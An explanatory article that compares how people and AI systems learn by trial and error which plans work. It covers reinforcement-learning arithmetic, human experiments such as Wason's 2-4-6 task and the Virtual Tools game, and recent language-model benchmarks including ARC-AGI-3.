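# Whether AI systems can learn by trial and error which plans work, compared with people

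## What it means to judge a plan by trying it

Learning by trial and error means acting, seeing the result, and acting differently next time if it was poor. Psychologists have studied it in animals for well over a century. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook on how computers do it, trace the idea to the 1850s, when Alexander Bain wrote of learning by "groping and experiment". They credit its classic statement to the psychologist Edward Thorndike, whose Law of Effect (1911) holds that an animal tends to repeat responses followed by satisfaction and drop those followed by discomfort. In 1948 Alan Turing described a machine that would learn in a similar way. It would choose at random where it had no instruction, cancel its tentative choices on a "pain" signal, and make them permanent on a "pleasure" signal.

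Reinforcement learning is the modern version of that sketch. In this kind of training, a system acts, receives a score for how well things went, and changes to get higher scores. AI systems now learn to play games and write code this way. It is hard to say how good they are at finding out which plans work, compared with people, because a plan may succeed once by luck and even the best available plan may fail on a single try.

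### A drive home, and the words for it

A plan is a series of actions, or a rule for choosing them, that someone adopts because they expect a certain result. For example, a commuter who leaves the office at six might take the river road instead of her usual highway because she expects it to get her home by half past. One drive along the river road, including the arrival time, is a trial. If she scores each drive 1 when she gets home by half past six and 0 when she doesn't, that score is the reward. The prediction error is the reward she got minus the reward she expected. If she gave the river road an even chance of getting her home on time, she expected a reward of 0.5, so arriving on time produces an error of +0.5.

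Her policy is the rule she uses to choose her next action, such as "river road when it's dry, highway when it rains". A value function is a learned estimate of how well things will turn out from each point she might reach. The estimate might be high for crossing the bridge at 6:15 but low for crossing it at 6:25. Reward and value can differ, since a slow first mile may lead onto an empty road. A world model is a learned representation of what an action will lead to, including facts such as where a turn comes out and how rain affects traffic. With one, she can work out the effect of a turn she has never made.

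Exploration is acting in order to learn something while accepting a worse immediate result, such as trying the river road on an evening when the highway looks more likely to get her home on time. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If she is well calibrated, she gets home on time on about seven in ten of the evenings when she gives herself a 70% chance. A single evening can't show whether she is. Someone can also be perfectly calibrated without knowing much, for example by saying "50%" every night about a road that works half the time, with no idea which nights will go badly.

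### Revising an estimate

The arithmetic at the bottom of most of these methods fits on one line:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, and the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one result moves the estimate. If the estimate for the river road starts at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.2, a success raises it to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A failure then lowers it to 0.6 + 0.2 × (0 − 0.6) = 0.48, slightly below where it started. In the opposite order, the same results would leave it at 0.52, because with a fixed learning rate the latest result always weighs most. At a rate of 0.2, a new result counts for 20% of the estimate, and ten drives later it counts for about 2%.

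That fading is useful if the world changes, as traffic does. But if the river road's success rate stays at 60%, an estimate that she revises at a rate of 0.2 will never settle on 0.6. It will keep varying, typically by about 16 percentage points either way. Sutton and Barto give an alternative, which is to set the learning rate to 1/n on the nth trial, so that the estimate is a plain average of all results so far. The average does settle, but as trials accumulate it reacts more and more slowly to changes such as roadworks.

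The rule only works on roads she takes. Sutton and Barto show how much this matters with 2,000 randomly generated problems, each offering ten actions with noisy rewards and 1,000 chances to choose. A learner that always picked the action that looked best so far found the best one in only about a third of the problems. It earned an average reward of about 1 per choice, when the best possible was about 1.55. In the other two-thirds, its first tries of the best action had gone badly, and it never tried that action again. A learner that chose at random one time in ten did better in the long run, even though its random choices meant it could pick the best action at most 91% of the time.

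Those random choices do little harm in a computer, but they can do damage on a road or in a factory. In Brodsky's article *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, Matt Riemer, a research engineer at IBM, says that reinforcement learning often seems to need far more exploration than a person would in the same situation. Barto adds that a robot has to collect its trials at the speed of the physical world, and that a fall may break it. A simulator, a program that stands in for the real environment, is appealing because it makes trials quick and harmless.

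### When the result comes late

The commuter learns whether she made it only at her front door, after a dozen decisions. She could wait until then and revise everything at once. Temporal-difference learning revises along the way, using each new estimate to correct the one before it. Its prediction error is

r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward on the step just taken, V(now) is the estimated value of the situation she was in, and V(next) is the estimated value of the one she has reached. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off; at γ = 1 they count in full. The learning rate times this error is then added to V(now), exactly as before.

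Sutton and Barto work through a drive home in which the "reward" is simply the minutes each leg takes, so that a positive error means the drive is going worse than predicted. With γ = 1, their figures give these errors:

| Point on the drive | Minutes elapsed | Predicted minutes to go | Temporal-difference error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the office | 0 | 30 | 5 + 35 − 30 = +10 |
| Reaching the car, in rain | 5 | 35 | 15 + 15 − 35 = −5 |
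| Leaving the highway | 20 | 15 | 10 + 10 − 15 = +5 |
| Side road, behind a truck | 30 | 10 | 10 + 3 − 10 = +3 |
| Home street | 40 | 3 | 3 + 0 − 3 = 0 |
| Home | 43 | 0 | |

The errors add up to 13 minutes, which is how much longer the drive took than the first guess of 30. The temporal-difference rule changes how this total is divided among the guesses. A driver who waits for the end compares her guess at the highway exit (15 minutes) with what the rest of the drive took (23) and finds an error of 8. The temporal-difference rule assigns only 5 of those minutes to that guess and the other 3 to the estimate for the side road. It also lets a commuter stuck in a jam correct her estimate for leaving the office before the drive is over. Sutton and Barto report that this method usually learns faster than waiting for the end when results are noisy, though at the time of writing nobody had proved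 that it must.

In 1961, Marvin Minsky named the problem of deciding which decisions in a long series deserve credit for its success the credit-assignment problem. Temporal differences partly solve it, but slowly in their simplest form. If the only reward comes at the very end, the first trial corrects only the estimate for the last situation before it, the next trial can also correct the estimate for the situation before that, and so on. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, treats credit assignment as the central bottleneck and finds that it gets worse as tasks get longer. It is worst for language-model agents, which are language models that act through tools over many steps and read the results. An agent may read forty files, change three and fail one test at the end, and that failure doesn't show which step was wrong.

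Animal brains seem to compute something close to this error. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues used electrodes to record dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys given drops of apple juice, in experiments that Sutton and Barto describe. At first the neurons fired when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had learned that a light came before the juice, the neurons fired at the light instead. If the juice then failed to come, their firing dropped below its normal level at about the moment the juice was due. We would expect this pattern from a prediction error, but not every neuron showed it, and the match in timing depends on assumptions about how the brain represents the delay between light and juice.

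### Knowing what paid off and knowing what leads where

A learner can find out two different things from a trial. In model-free learning, it learns that an action worked. In model-based learning, it learns what the action caused, which it can add to a world model and use to plan.

Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between model-based and model-free learning with a rat in a small maze. The rat turns left or right twice and reaches one of four boxes. The left branch leads to rewards of 0 and 4, the right branch to 2 and 3. After many runs, both kinds of learner go left, then right, to reach the 4. If the rat is then placed directly in that box and finds that the reward has fallen to 1, a model-based learner changes its route at once, turning right at the start to collect the 3, without running the maze again. A model-free learner has stored only that "left, then right" is good, so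 it has to repeat the old route, perhaps many times, before the stored values fall.

Rats can act on a plan or out of habit. In 1981, Adams and Dickinson trained rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of them ill after they ate pellets while the lever was absent. When the lever came back, those rats pressed it less from the first session, although pressing had never made them sick. A year later, Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. The first group cut back as before, but the second kept pressing, apparently because long practice had turned a plan into a habit.

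The usual test for people is the two-step task, which *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* describes. A player chooses left or right, which leads to a green or a yellow screen, and then makes a second choice that may or may not be rewarded. Left usually leads to green and right to yellow. Sometimes a player presses left, gets the less common yellow screen and then wins. A player who just repeats rewarded choices will press left again, while one who plans will press right because it usually leads to yellow. Researchers generally think people mix the two strategies, and *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* explains why a mixture might make sense. Planning takes time and computation but makes good use of each observation, especially when things change, while stored values are quick to use but take more observations to learn. Planning also depends on an accurate model of the world. A commuter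 who hears on the radio that a bridge is shut can choose another route before leaving her desk, but only if she is right about where the bridge is.

### What a verdict costs

None of this says how many trials it takes before a conclusion deserves any trust. Sutton and Barto say only that when results are noisy the learner must try each action many times. Ordinary statistics gives a figure. Suppose the river road works 60% of the time and the highway 50%, and the commuter wants to tell them apart by the usual standards: if the two were equally good, she would wrongly declare a difference 5% of the time (the significance level), and if the gap is real, she would detect it 80% of the time (the power). Then

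trials of each road ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. The middle term measures how much results vary by luck, and the denominator is the square of the gap between the roads. The total is 770 drives, or about three years of working days, and the traffic will have changed by then. Because the gap is squared, small gaps take many more trials to detect. Telling 55% from 50% takes about 1,560 trials of each plan, while telling 90% from 50% takes fewer than 20. If a plan's result never varies, one trial is enough. An outcome that matters but almost never happens, such as a fatal crash, needs far more trials than any of these.

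The driver may not need a firm conclusion if she only wants to pick a road. After 20 drives on each, the better road will be ahead roughly three times in four if ties are settled by a coin toss, which is decent for a choice she can reverse. A hospital choosing a treatment would want more evidence. How much is enough depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, and this is a reason to be careful with claims like "the system learned that the plan works".

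The choice of which trials to run also matters. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) measured the skill of choosing trials separately from the skill of interpreting their results. Their game has four buttons, one of which lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds, with some buttons blocked on any given round, and then names the odd one out. Guessing would be right 25% of the time and perfect play 67.8%. The 46 people who each completed 100 games were right about 61% of the time, and the best language models did about as well. Guiomar and colleagues then worked out how a perfect reasoner would have done with each player's presses. Several models that reasoned at length before answering matched or beat people at drawing conclusions from the results. Every model chose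 its presses less well than people did, and the difference was clear in all but one of the conditions tested. Longer reasoning reduced the accuracy lost to bad conclusions by 10.9 percentage points on average, but reduced the accuracy lost to badly chosen presses by only 3.0.

This test used one small, artificial game, and newer models have overtaken the GPT-5 generation it tested. Still, a system can be good at interpreting evidence and mediocre at gathering it.

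### Two places to keep a lesson

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, produces text using its parameters, billions of numbers set during training. The results of trying a plan can change the model's later behaviour in two ways.

The first is to change the model's parameters. Developers have the model attempt a problem many times, score the attempts and adjust the parameters to make attempts like the better ones more likely. Mathematics suits this well, Riemer told Brodsky, because a program can check whether the answer is right. The change remains in the model for every later use. But an update takes a lot of computation, and one that helps with some tasks can hurt performance on others. Sutton is among those who now want AI to train mainly on its own experience.

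The other route, learning in context, leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The record of earlier attempts is in the text the model is working from, or in notes that it reads back, so the model can use that record on the next try. Space for this text is limited, so old and new experience compete for it, and the model has to process all of it again each time. If somebody deletes the notes, the model loses the lessons recorded in them.

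In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, a total of 109 tasks, in a separate stream for each of four settings: a code repository, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a database. They scored the model on each task before it could learn anything from that task. It succeeded 28.8% of the time with no memory of earlier attempts, and 49.4% with past attempts in its context, using the best of four methods for choosing which to keep. Adding reward-driven changes to its parameters raised that to 51.6%.

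In this experiment, most of the gain came from notes. When it had past attempts to refer to, the model looked fewer things up, which saved effort, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its own work. Parameter training partly restored the checking. Whether the same balance holds for much larger models is an open question.

Notes can also be more refined than a record of old attempts. In *TextualRL*, Huai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models make several attempts at the same task under the same instructions, compared the attempts, and proposed changes to the instructions. They kept a change only if it raised rewards on separate tasks set aside for testing, which guards against changes that help on one task but hurt on the others. Across six benchmarks, this raised accuracy by an average of 24.4 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 15.3 for the smaller Qwen3.8-27B,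 without changing any of the models' parameters.

### What to ask of a claim to have learned

When someone reports that a machine or a person has learned by trial and error which plan works, the first question is what signal the learner received, such as a clean score, a human opinion, a profit or a patient's survival. The next is how soon the signal came, since more decisions could have contributed to a late result. It also matters how many trials the learner needed, and whether that was enough to rule out luck. Other questions are what losses or harm the errors caused, who bore them, and whether the lesson carried over to situations the learner had not met. Backgammon has around 10²⁰ positions, so even a program that plays for years will see almost none of them. Nearly everything it does in a real game depends on resemblance to positions it has seen before.

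## How people revise their ideas after a failed attempt

A failed attempt shows that a plan didn't work, at least that time, but not what to change. The simplest learning rules lower the estimated value of whatever the learner did last. People usually also form an idea of why the attempt failed, which influences what they try next. They can solve an unfamiliar problem in a few tries if that idea is good, but they can also succeed several times in a row with an idea that is wrong.

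### A handful of tries

In *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning*, Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum (2019) studied how people revise their ideas after a failed attempt, using a computer game called Virtual Tools. Each level is a flat scene of ledges, balls and containers, and the goal is to get a red object into a green area. The player chooses one of three unfamiliar tools and places it somewhere in the scene. The program then starts the physics simulation, and objects fall, roll and tip over. If the red object misses, the player resets the scene and tries again. The player loses very little by failing and can watch how the failure happened.

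Allen and colleagues recruited 94 people online and gave each of them 14 levels from a set of 20. Players could leave a level after solving it or after two minutes. They solved 81% of levels on average, with success rates ranging from 31% on the hardest level to 100% on the easiest, and made about 4.5 attempts per level. Even their first attempts depended on the details of the scene. The set included six pairs of nearly identical levels, and for four of those pairs the researchers could tell from the first attempt which version a player had faced.

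In a level named Launch, one player first changed strategy and then refined the new one. The player began by laying a tool down as a bridge, apparently expecting the ball to start rolling by itself. When it didn't, the player looked for a way to launch it. After several tries, the player found that a tool could hook around a ledge and set the ball moving, and then took several more tries to position the tool correctly.

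### Sample, simulate, update

To explain how people manage with so few attempts, Allen and colleagues wrote a program called "Sample, Simulate, Update" that plays the game the way they think people do.

1. **Sample.** The program picks an object that can move, then a position above or below it, and any of the three tools. This is its prior knowledge, and it is crude: a tool that touches nothing will probably change nothing.
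2. **Simulate.** It runs the idea through a physics engine like those in video games. The engine adds random errors to collisions, because people predict collisions imprecisely. The program runs each idea four times and averages the results.
3. **Try.** If the average score is high enough, the program places the tool for real. If about five ideas go by and none is good enough, it tries the best of them anyway.
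4. **Update.** For each tool, the program keeps a spread of positions worth trying. It shifts that spread towards positions that scored well, whether in simulation or in a real attempt, and then samples again.

The score in the second step is

reward = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool ÷ closest distance without it)

If the ball would pass 100 pixels from the green area without the tool but comes within 30 pixels with it, the reward is 0.7. This lets the program learn from near misses, which would all count as zero in a plain record of success and failure. To avoid getting stuck on one mediocre idea, the program sometimes goes back to the broad guesses of the first step. This exploration happens only in simulation, so it doesn't use up any attempts.

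The program averaged 4.24 attempts per level against 4.48 for people, and mostly the same levels were hard for both, with a correlation of 0.86 between their success rates. Removing the program's prior knowledge, simulation or updating made its results less like people's. Without further adjustment, the program also predicted the results of 50 new players on ten new levels well, but on those levels removing the updating made no reliable difference. The evidence that people rely on prior knowledge and mental simulation is therefore stronger than the evidence that they revise their ideas in this particular way.

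Another version of the program tried to learn the game's physics, such as how heavy and how slippery the objects were, from its observations. It did no better than a version that learned nothing between attempts. Players probably weren't learning much about physics. They already knew roughly how things fall and bounce, and had to find out which part of that knowledge would solve the puzzle.

The program is still a simplified account of what people do. People can work backwards from a goal, for example by seeing that a ball must first get over a barrier. The program succeeded 8% of the time on a puzzle that called for this, and 10% of the time on a puzzle in which one tool exactly fits a hole, a coincidence many people notice quickly. But prior knowledge can also slow people down. On one level, many people kept trying to knock a container over from above, while the program soon found that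 a tool placed underneath would tip it.

Allen and colleagues also tested a deep neural network that learned from rewards and had no physics engine. They trained it on 4,500 randomly generated levels, then let it revise its choices between attempts with the same update step. It did worst of all the serious alternatives, solving levels at a rate barely above chance. This result shows that one model-free method, published in 2015, gained little from a lot of practice on similar puzzles, but it isn't evidence about current systems.

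### Working out why an answer was wrong

A Virtual Tools player can see the ball miss, but someone who looks up a fact and gets it wrong may learn only that the answer was wrong, and has to work out why. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TEC*, studied how people do this. They gave 46 people, mostly university students, 58 factual questions that WebGPT, an early AI system with web search, had failed to answer. Participants searched the web in their own way while a browser extension recorded what they did. After a wrong answer, they watched a replay of their search, recorded what they thought had gone wrong and what they would change, and tried again. They could give up after five failures. The study collected 5,370 trials, with 2,946 diagnoses of errors.

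People's plans depended on why they thought they had failed. When they thought they had given the answer in the wrong format, 57% of their plans were to correct the format. When they blamed an unreliable source, 44% were to examine the material more thoroughly. Vaguer diagnoses led to less definite plans. For example, people who blamed an ineffective search were about equally likely to plan a better search (32%) or more thorough reading (34%).

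People entered the diagnosis and the plan on the same form, so some of this match may only show that they explained themselves consistently. Their searches are better evidence. Zhang and colleagues measured how close each search was in meaning to the original question and found that people's searches moved further from it with each attempt. Searches by the language model GPT-4o-mini changed in wording but stayed close in meaning.

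One of the questions was who first sang "Smoke Gets in Your Eyes". One participant answered Gertrude Niesen, who had recorded the song, then decided they had misread the question and looked further. Their second answer, Tamara Drasin, who sang it in the original Broadway show in 1933, was right. A language model without web access named one artist after another and failed five times. A model that received search results alternated between "Niesen" and "Tamara" without finding Tamara's surname. A third set-up, which could search and choose which pages to open, answered correctly on the fourth try.

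This third set-up did best overall. Zhang and colleagues ran it with two models and gave each up to five tries:

| | Right on first try | Right within five tries | Recovered after a failed first try |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.6% | 88.9% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 79.3% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50.0% | 64.8% | 29.6% |

The better model did slightly better than people on the first try, and all of the human advantage came on later tries. But GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-8B are small models, far less capable than the frontier models of 2026, so the gap can't be assumed to hold for current models. The better model's 50.0% is also based on only 24 questions that it failed at first, 12 of which it then got right.

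The recovery rate reflects luck as well as learning from mistakes, because anyone who gets four more tries will sometimes succeed by chance. If the chance of success had been the same on each of those tries, people's 74.5% would correspond to about 29% per try and the model's 50.0% to about 16%. To measure how much diagnosing errors helped, Zhang and colleagues would have needed a group that tried again without diagnosing them.

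### Children who test one thing at a time

A diagnosis is a guess until someone tests it, and a good test separates the possible causes. Children can do this before they start school. Cook, Goodman and Schulz (2011), in *Where science starts*, showed 60 children, aged about four and a half, a toy that lit up and played music when certain beads touched it. Each child saw four beads tried one at a time. All four worked for one group, but only two worked for the others. The experimenter then brought out two new pairs of beads, one that could be pulled apart and one that was glued together. Each pair set off the toy. The experimenter said she wondered what made it go, then left the child to play for a minute.

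The useful test was to pull the first pair apart and try each bead alone. One of the 20 children who had seen every bead work did this, compared with 19 of the 40 who had seen some beads fail. The groups otherwise played in much the same way, so the second group wasn't simply trying more things.

Cook and colleagues describe the value of a test as its expected information gain, the average amount by which it should reduce uncertainty. Suppose each bead has an even chance of working. Once a pair has set off the toy, three equally likely possibilities remain: only the first bead works, only the second does, or both do. Putting the pair back on the toy can't distinguish between them. If the child tries the first bead alone, the toy stays dark a third of the time, meaning only the second bead works. Otherwise it lights up, and two possibilities are left. One bit is the information gained from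 a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The child starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and testing the first bead removes 0.92 of them on average. Trying the second bead removes the rest. A child who expects every bead to work can expect to learn almost nothing from either test.

In a second experiment, 40 more children had only the glued pair, and nobody had shown them how to test its beads separately. Nine of the 20 who had seen some beads fail stood the pair on end, so that only one bead touched the toy, and then tried the other end. Only one of the 20 who had seen every bead work did this. The researchers hadn't thought of the test until they saw children do it in pilot sessions.

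The children were wrong about the toy, which the experimenter controlled with a hidden switch, but their test made sense given what they believed. About half of them never ran it, even though they had so few possibilities to consider. Cook and colleagues expect that extra variables or strong beliefs about the answer would easily disrupt the skill, and they don't claim that the children understood the general principle.

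### The 2-4-6 task

The children who ran these tests had nearly all just seen some beads fail. Adults who see only successes may not think to look for a failure. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology undergraduates that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule he had in mind. To find the rule, they wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce the rule only when they felt highly confident.

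Most people first guess something like "the numbers go up by two". A student with this guess might try 8, 10, 12, then 20, 22, 24, then 1, 3, 5, and grow more confident as each set fits. But Wason's rule was only that the numbers increase, so sets that go up by two always fit and can never expose the mistake. The student would discover it by trying 2, 4, 7, which fits the rule even though it doesn't go up by two. Trying 6, 4, 2 wouldn't help, because it breaks both the guess and the real rule, so the student would hear the "no" they expected.

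Six of the 29 students got the rule right on their first announcement. Another 22 announced a wrong rule first, and one never announced a rule. The six had tried eight sets on average before announcing a rule, and most of those sets went against ideas they had written down. The 22 had tried fewer than four on average, and most of those agreed with their ideas.

Hearing that a rule was wrong often didn't help students much. In just over half the cases, the next set of numbers a student tried still fitted the rule that Wason had just rejected. Some students announced the same rule again in different words. One first proposed that the middle number was the mean of the other two, then that the third number was the second plus the difference between the first two. Both rules describe evenly spaced numbers.

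Most of the students recovered in the end. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of the same habit in language models, gives the final count as 21 of 29. Wason had also designed the task so that students who looked only for agreement with their guesses would almost certainly be misled. He asked them to use as few sets as possible, which discouraged extra checks, and the only penalty for a wrong announcement was more time.

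### When it is reasonable to test what should work

Many psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) argued that the students were following a more general habit of testing an idea by trying cases where it predicts success. They named this habit the positive test strategy and argued that it is often a good way to find out that an idea is wrong.

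Their example is a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to sell a product. A positive test is to run a television commercial. A negative test is to run some other kind of advertisement, which the manufacturer expects to fail. Which of them can expose a mistake depends on what really works:

| What really works | The guess is | Can a television commercial expose the mistake? | Can another kind of advertisement? |
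|---|---|---|---|
| Any visual advertisement | Too narrow | No | Yes |
| Only prime-time television | Too broad | Yes | No |
| Anything funny | Partly right | Yes | Yes |
| Only radio | Completely wrong | Yes | Yes |
| Television commercials | Right | No mistake to find | No mistake to find |

Wason's task belongs in the first row, the only one where positive tests can never reveal an existing mistake. In ordinary life, people don't know which row they are in, but Klayman and Ha showed that they can still estimate which kind of test is more likely to prove them wrong. Suppose that a fraction p of all the options work, and that the guess picks out about the same fraction. Then

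chance that a positive test exposes a mistake ≈ chance that a negative test does × (1 − p) / p

If fewer than half of the options work, positive tests are more likely than negative tests to reveal a mistake in a guess. Suppose 100 of 1,000 possible advertisements would succeed. The manufacturer's guess also picks out 100, of which 60 would succeed, so it includes 40 failures and misses 40 successes. A positive test tries one of the 100 advertisements the guess picks out and has a 40% chance of finding a failure. A negative test tries one of the other 900 and has only about a 4% chance of finding a missed success.

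Klayman and Ha argue that most real questions are like this, because people usually want to explain something uncommon, such as an illness or a successful product. Even Wason's rule was fairly selective, since only about one in six random sets of three numbers is in increasing order. His students went wrong because their guess, "goes up by two", was much too narrow and covered only a tiny part of the sets that fit. The calculation also assumes that each test gives a reliable answer. A good commercial can flop by bad luck, so one failure is weak evidence that the idea behind it was wrong.

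The harm from each kind of mistake matters too. An employer may worry more about hiring someone incompetent than about turning away someone good, and can learn about bad hires by checking on the people who looked promising. A doctor screening for a dangerous infection should worry more about the patients who tested negative. Klayman and Ha also cite experiments suggesting that people concentrate more on actions that work when they are rewarded for each success than when they are rewarded only for finding the rule. Concentrating on those actions may be enough for someone who just needs a plan that works. A manufacturer whose television commercials sell the product can make money without learning that magazine advertisements would have sold it too.

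A small change to Wason's task helped people a great deal. In a 1980 experiment that Klayman and Ha describe, Tweney and colleagues labeled each set of numbers "DAX" or "MED" instead of saying whether it fit the rule. Sets that fit Wason's original rule were DAX, and all others were MED. People ran even fewer negative tests than usual, but because they now had two rules to find, they ran positive tests of both. When a set they expected to be MED turned out to be DAX, it showed them that their guess about the DAX rule was too narrow.

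Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026), in *FALSIFYBENCH*, used Klayman and Ha's analysis to test 12 language models on a word version of Wason's task. A model might see three vertebrates when the hidden rule was "animals", and it had 20 turns to find the rule by proposing other sets of three. GPT-5.2-Chat did best, solving 75% of 100 games, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Models that didn't reason at length before answering ran positive tests 66% to 82% of the time, and the best of them solved 41%. Long reasoning didn't always help, since GPT-5-Nano, a small model that also reasons before answering, solved only 12%. Bertolazzi and colleagues didn't give their games to people, so these scores can't be compared with those of Wason's students. Some failures came from the guesses themselves. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point considered a rule about spelling,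 such as all the words starting with the same letter.

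## People and AI in games without instructions

In a video game, people and machines can face the same screen, controls and score, so researchers have often used games to compare how fast they learn. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) described a system trained on 49 Atari 2600 games. On 29 of them, it scored at least three-quarters as much as a professional games tester. The tester had practised each game for about two hours, while the system had the equivalent of about 38 days of play. *Human Learning in Atari* (Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues, 2017) found that ordinary people got good at several such games within minutes. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) described a system that learned 90 Atari-style games about as fast as people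 did. It wrote its guesses about a game's rules as a short program, ran that program to predict what its moves would do, and revised it when its predictions were wrong. But it started with a list of the objects on the screen and a language for describing such games, both supplied by the researchers.

Unlike Atari games, the games in ARC-AGI-3 show no score, so the player has to work out what counts as winning as well as how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to compare how efficiently AI systems and people learn new skills, built the games and described them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). In March 2026 the best AI systems scored below 1%. By September one system had scored 99.9%, though the test conditions were disputed.

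### What a player sees

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. The possible controls are five keys, an undo button and a way to select a cell, but each game uses only some of them, and no text explains what they do. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things and conventions such as green for "go". Players can still use very general knowledge, for example that objects hold together and bump into each other, or that something that moves may be pursuing a goal.

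The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which one key turns a bucket and another pours paint. The player has to discover what each key does, notice a small picture in the top left corner and guess that the aim is to copy it. The plan is then to line up the bucket before dipping it.

Each game has several levels, and the later ones require players to combine what they learned in the earlier ones. The first level is easy enough that random key presses sometimes solve it. In the game ls20, they succeed once in 355 tries. The foundation tested the later levels with up to a million random moves to make sure nobody could pass them by luck.

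There are 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, the "semi-private" set, and keeps the last 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so a system that has practised on the public games can't just repeat what worked there.

### Counting moves

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458. In 90-minute sessions, they tried games they had never seen and were prompted to stop after 20 minutes on any one game. Ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. Successful attempts took about eight minutes. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people solved each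 one, though a typical person wouldn't solve them all.

The score compares the number of moves. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many moves they made and takes the middle one as the human baseline. If there are two in the middle, it takes the slower. The first version of the rules, in March, had used the second-best of the ten people and gave no credit for beating them, according to the news site The Decoder. The April revision made the comparison easier for AI systems in both respects. Its formula for a level is

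level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If the human baseline is 10 moves and a model takes 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. The foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, so any level the model finishes earns at least 4%. A model that beats the baseline can earn up to 115% for a level, which can make up for slightly slow play on other levels, but no game can count for more than 100%.

Later levels count for more in an ARC-AGI-3 score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. A model that finishes the first three levels in as many moves as people take and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. One that finishes all five levels but takes twice as many moves as people scores 25%. A model can therefore finish more games than another and still get a lower score.

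The count includes every move a player makes when first playing a game, even those made only to find out what a key does. Exploration therefore affects the score, and a system that tries everything until something works will score close to zero even if it always wins in the end.

Ordinary players fall well short of 100% on this measure. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders estimate from the game records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, but a figure of that size is plausible because people who gave up got nothing for the levels they missed, and the squaring heavily penalizes anyone slower than the median finisher. Some commentators have assumed much higher scores. In the newsletter post *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, for example, Alberto puts people reliably above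 90%.

### From 0.5% to 99.9%

When the foundation launched the games, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did best on the semi-private set, with 0.50%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43%, at a cost of about $10,000, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. Opus 4.8 later reached 1.5%, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, according to Alberto. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% the same month, about four times the previous record, according to The Decoder.

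GPT-6 Astra's scores followed on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software that shows the model the game screen, passes the model's moves to the game and controls how much of its earlier work the model can see. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets long.

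ARC Prize announced its results for the year on 4 December. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the announcement, gives figures for newer models, and the gap between the two harnesses appears again:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
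| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | not reported |

The December announcement also gave the results of a competition for programs built specially for these games, which must run without an internet connection. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, Faisal reports, though nobody claimed the $700,000 grand prize. According to the runner-up's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, its entry finished 1.40 percentage points behind, among 4,923 teams. Tufa Labs had also won a small preview contest in 2025, with 12.58%. Its program in that contest learned which moves would change the screen and tried many of them.

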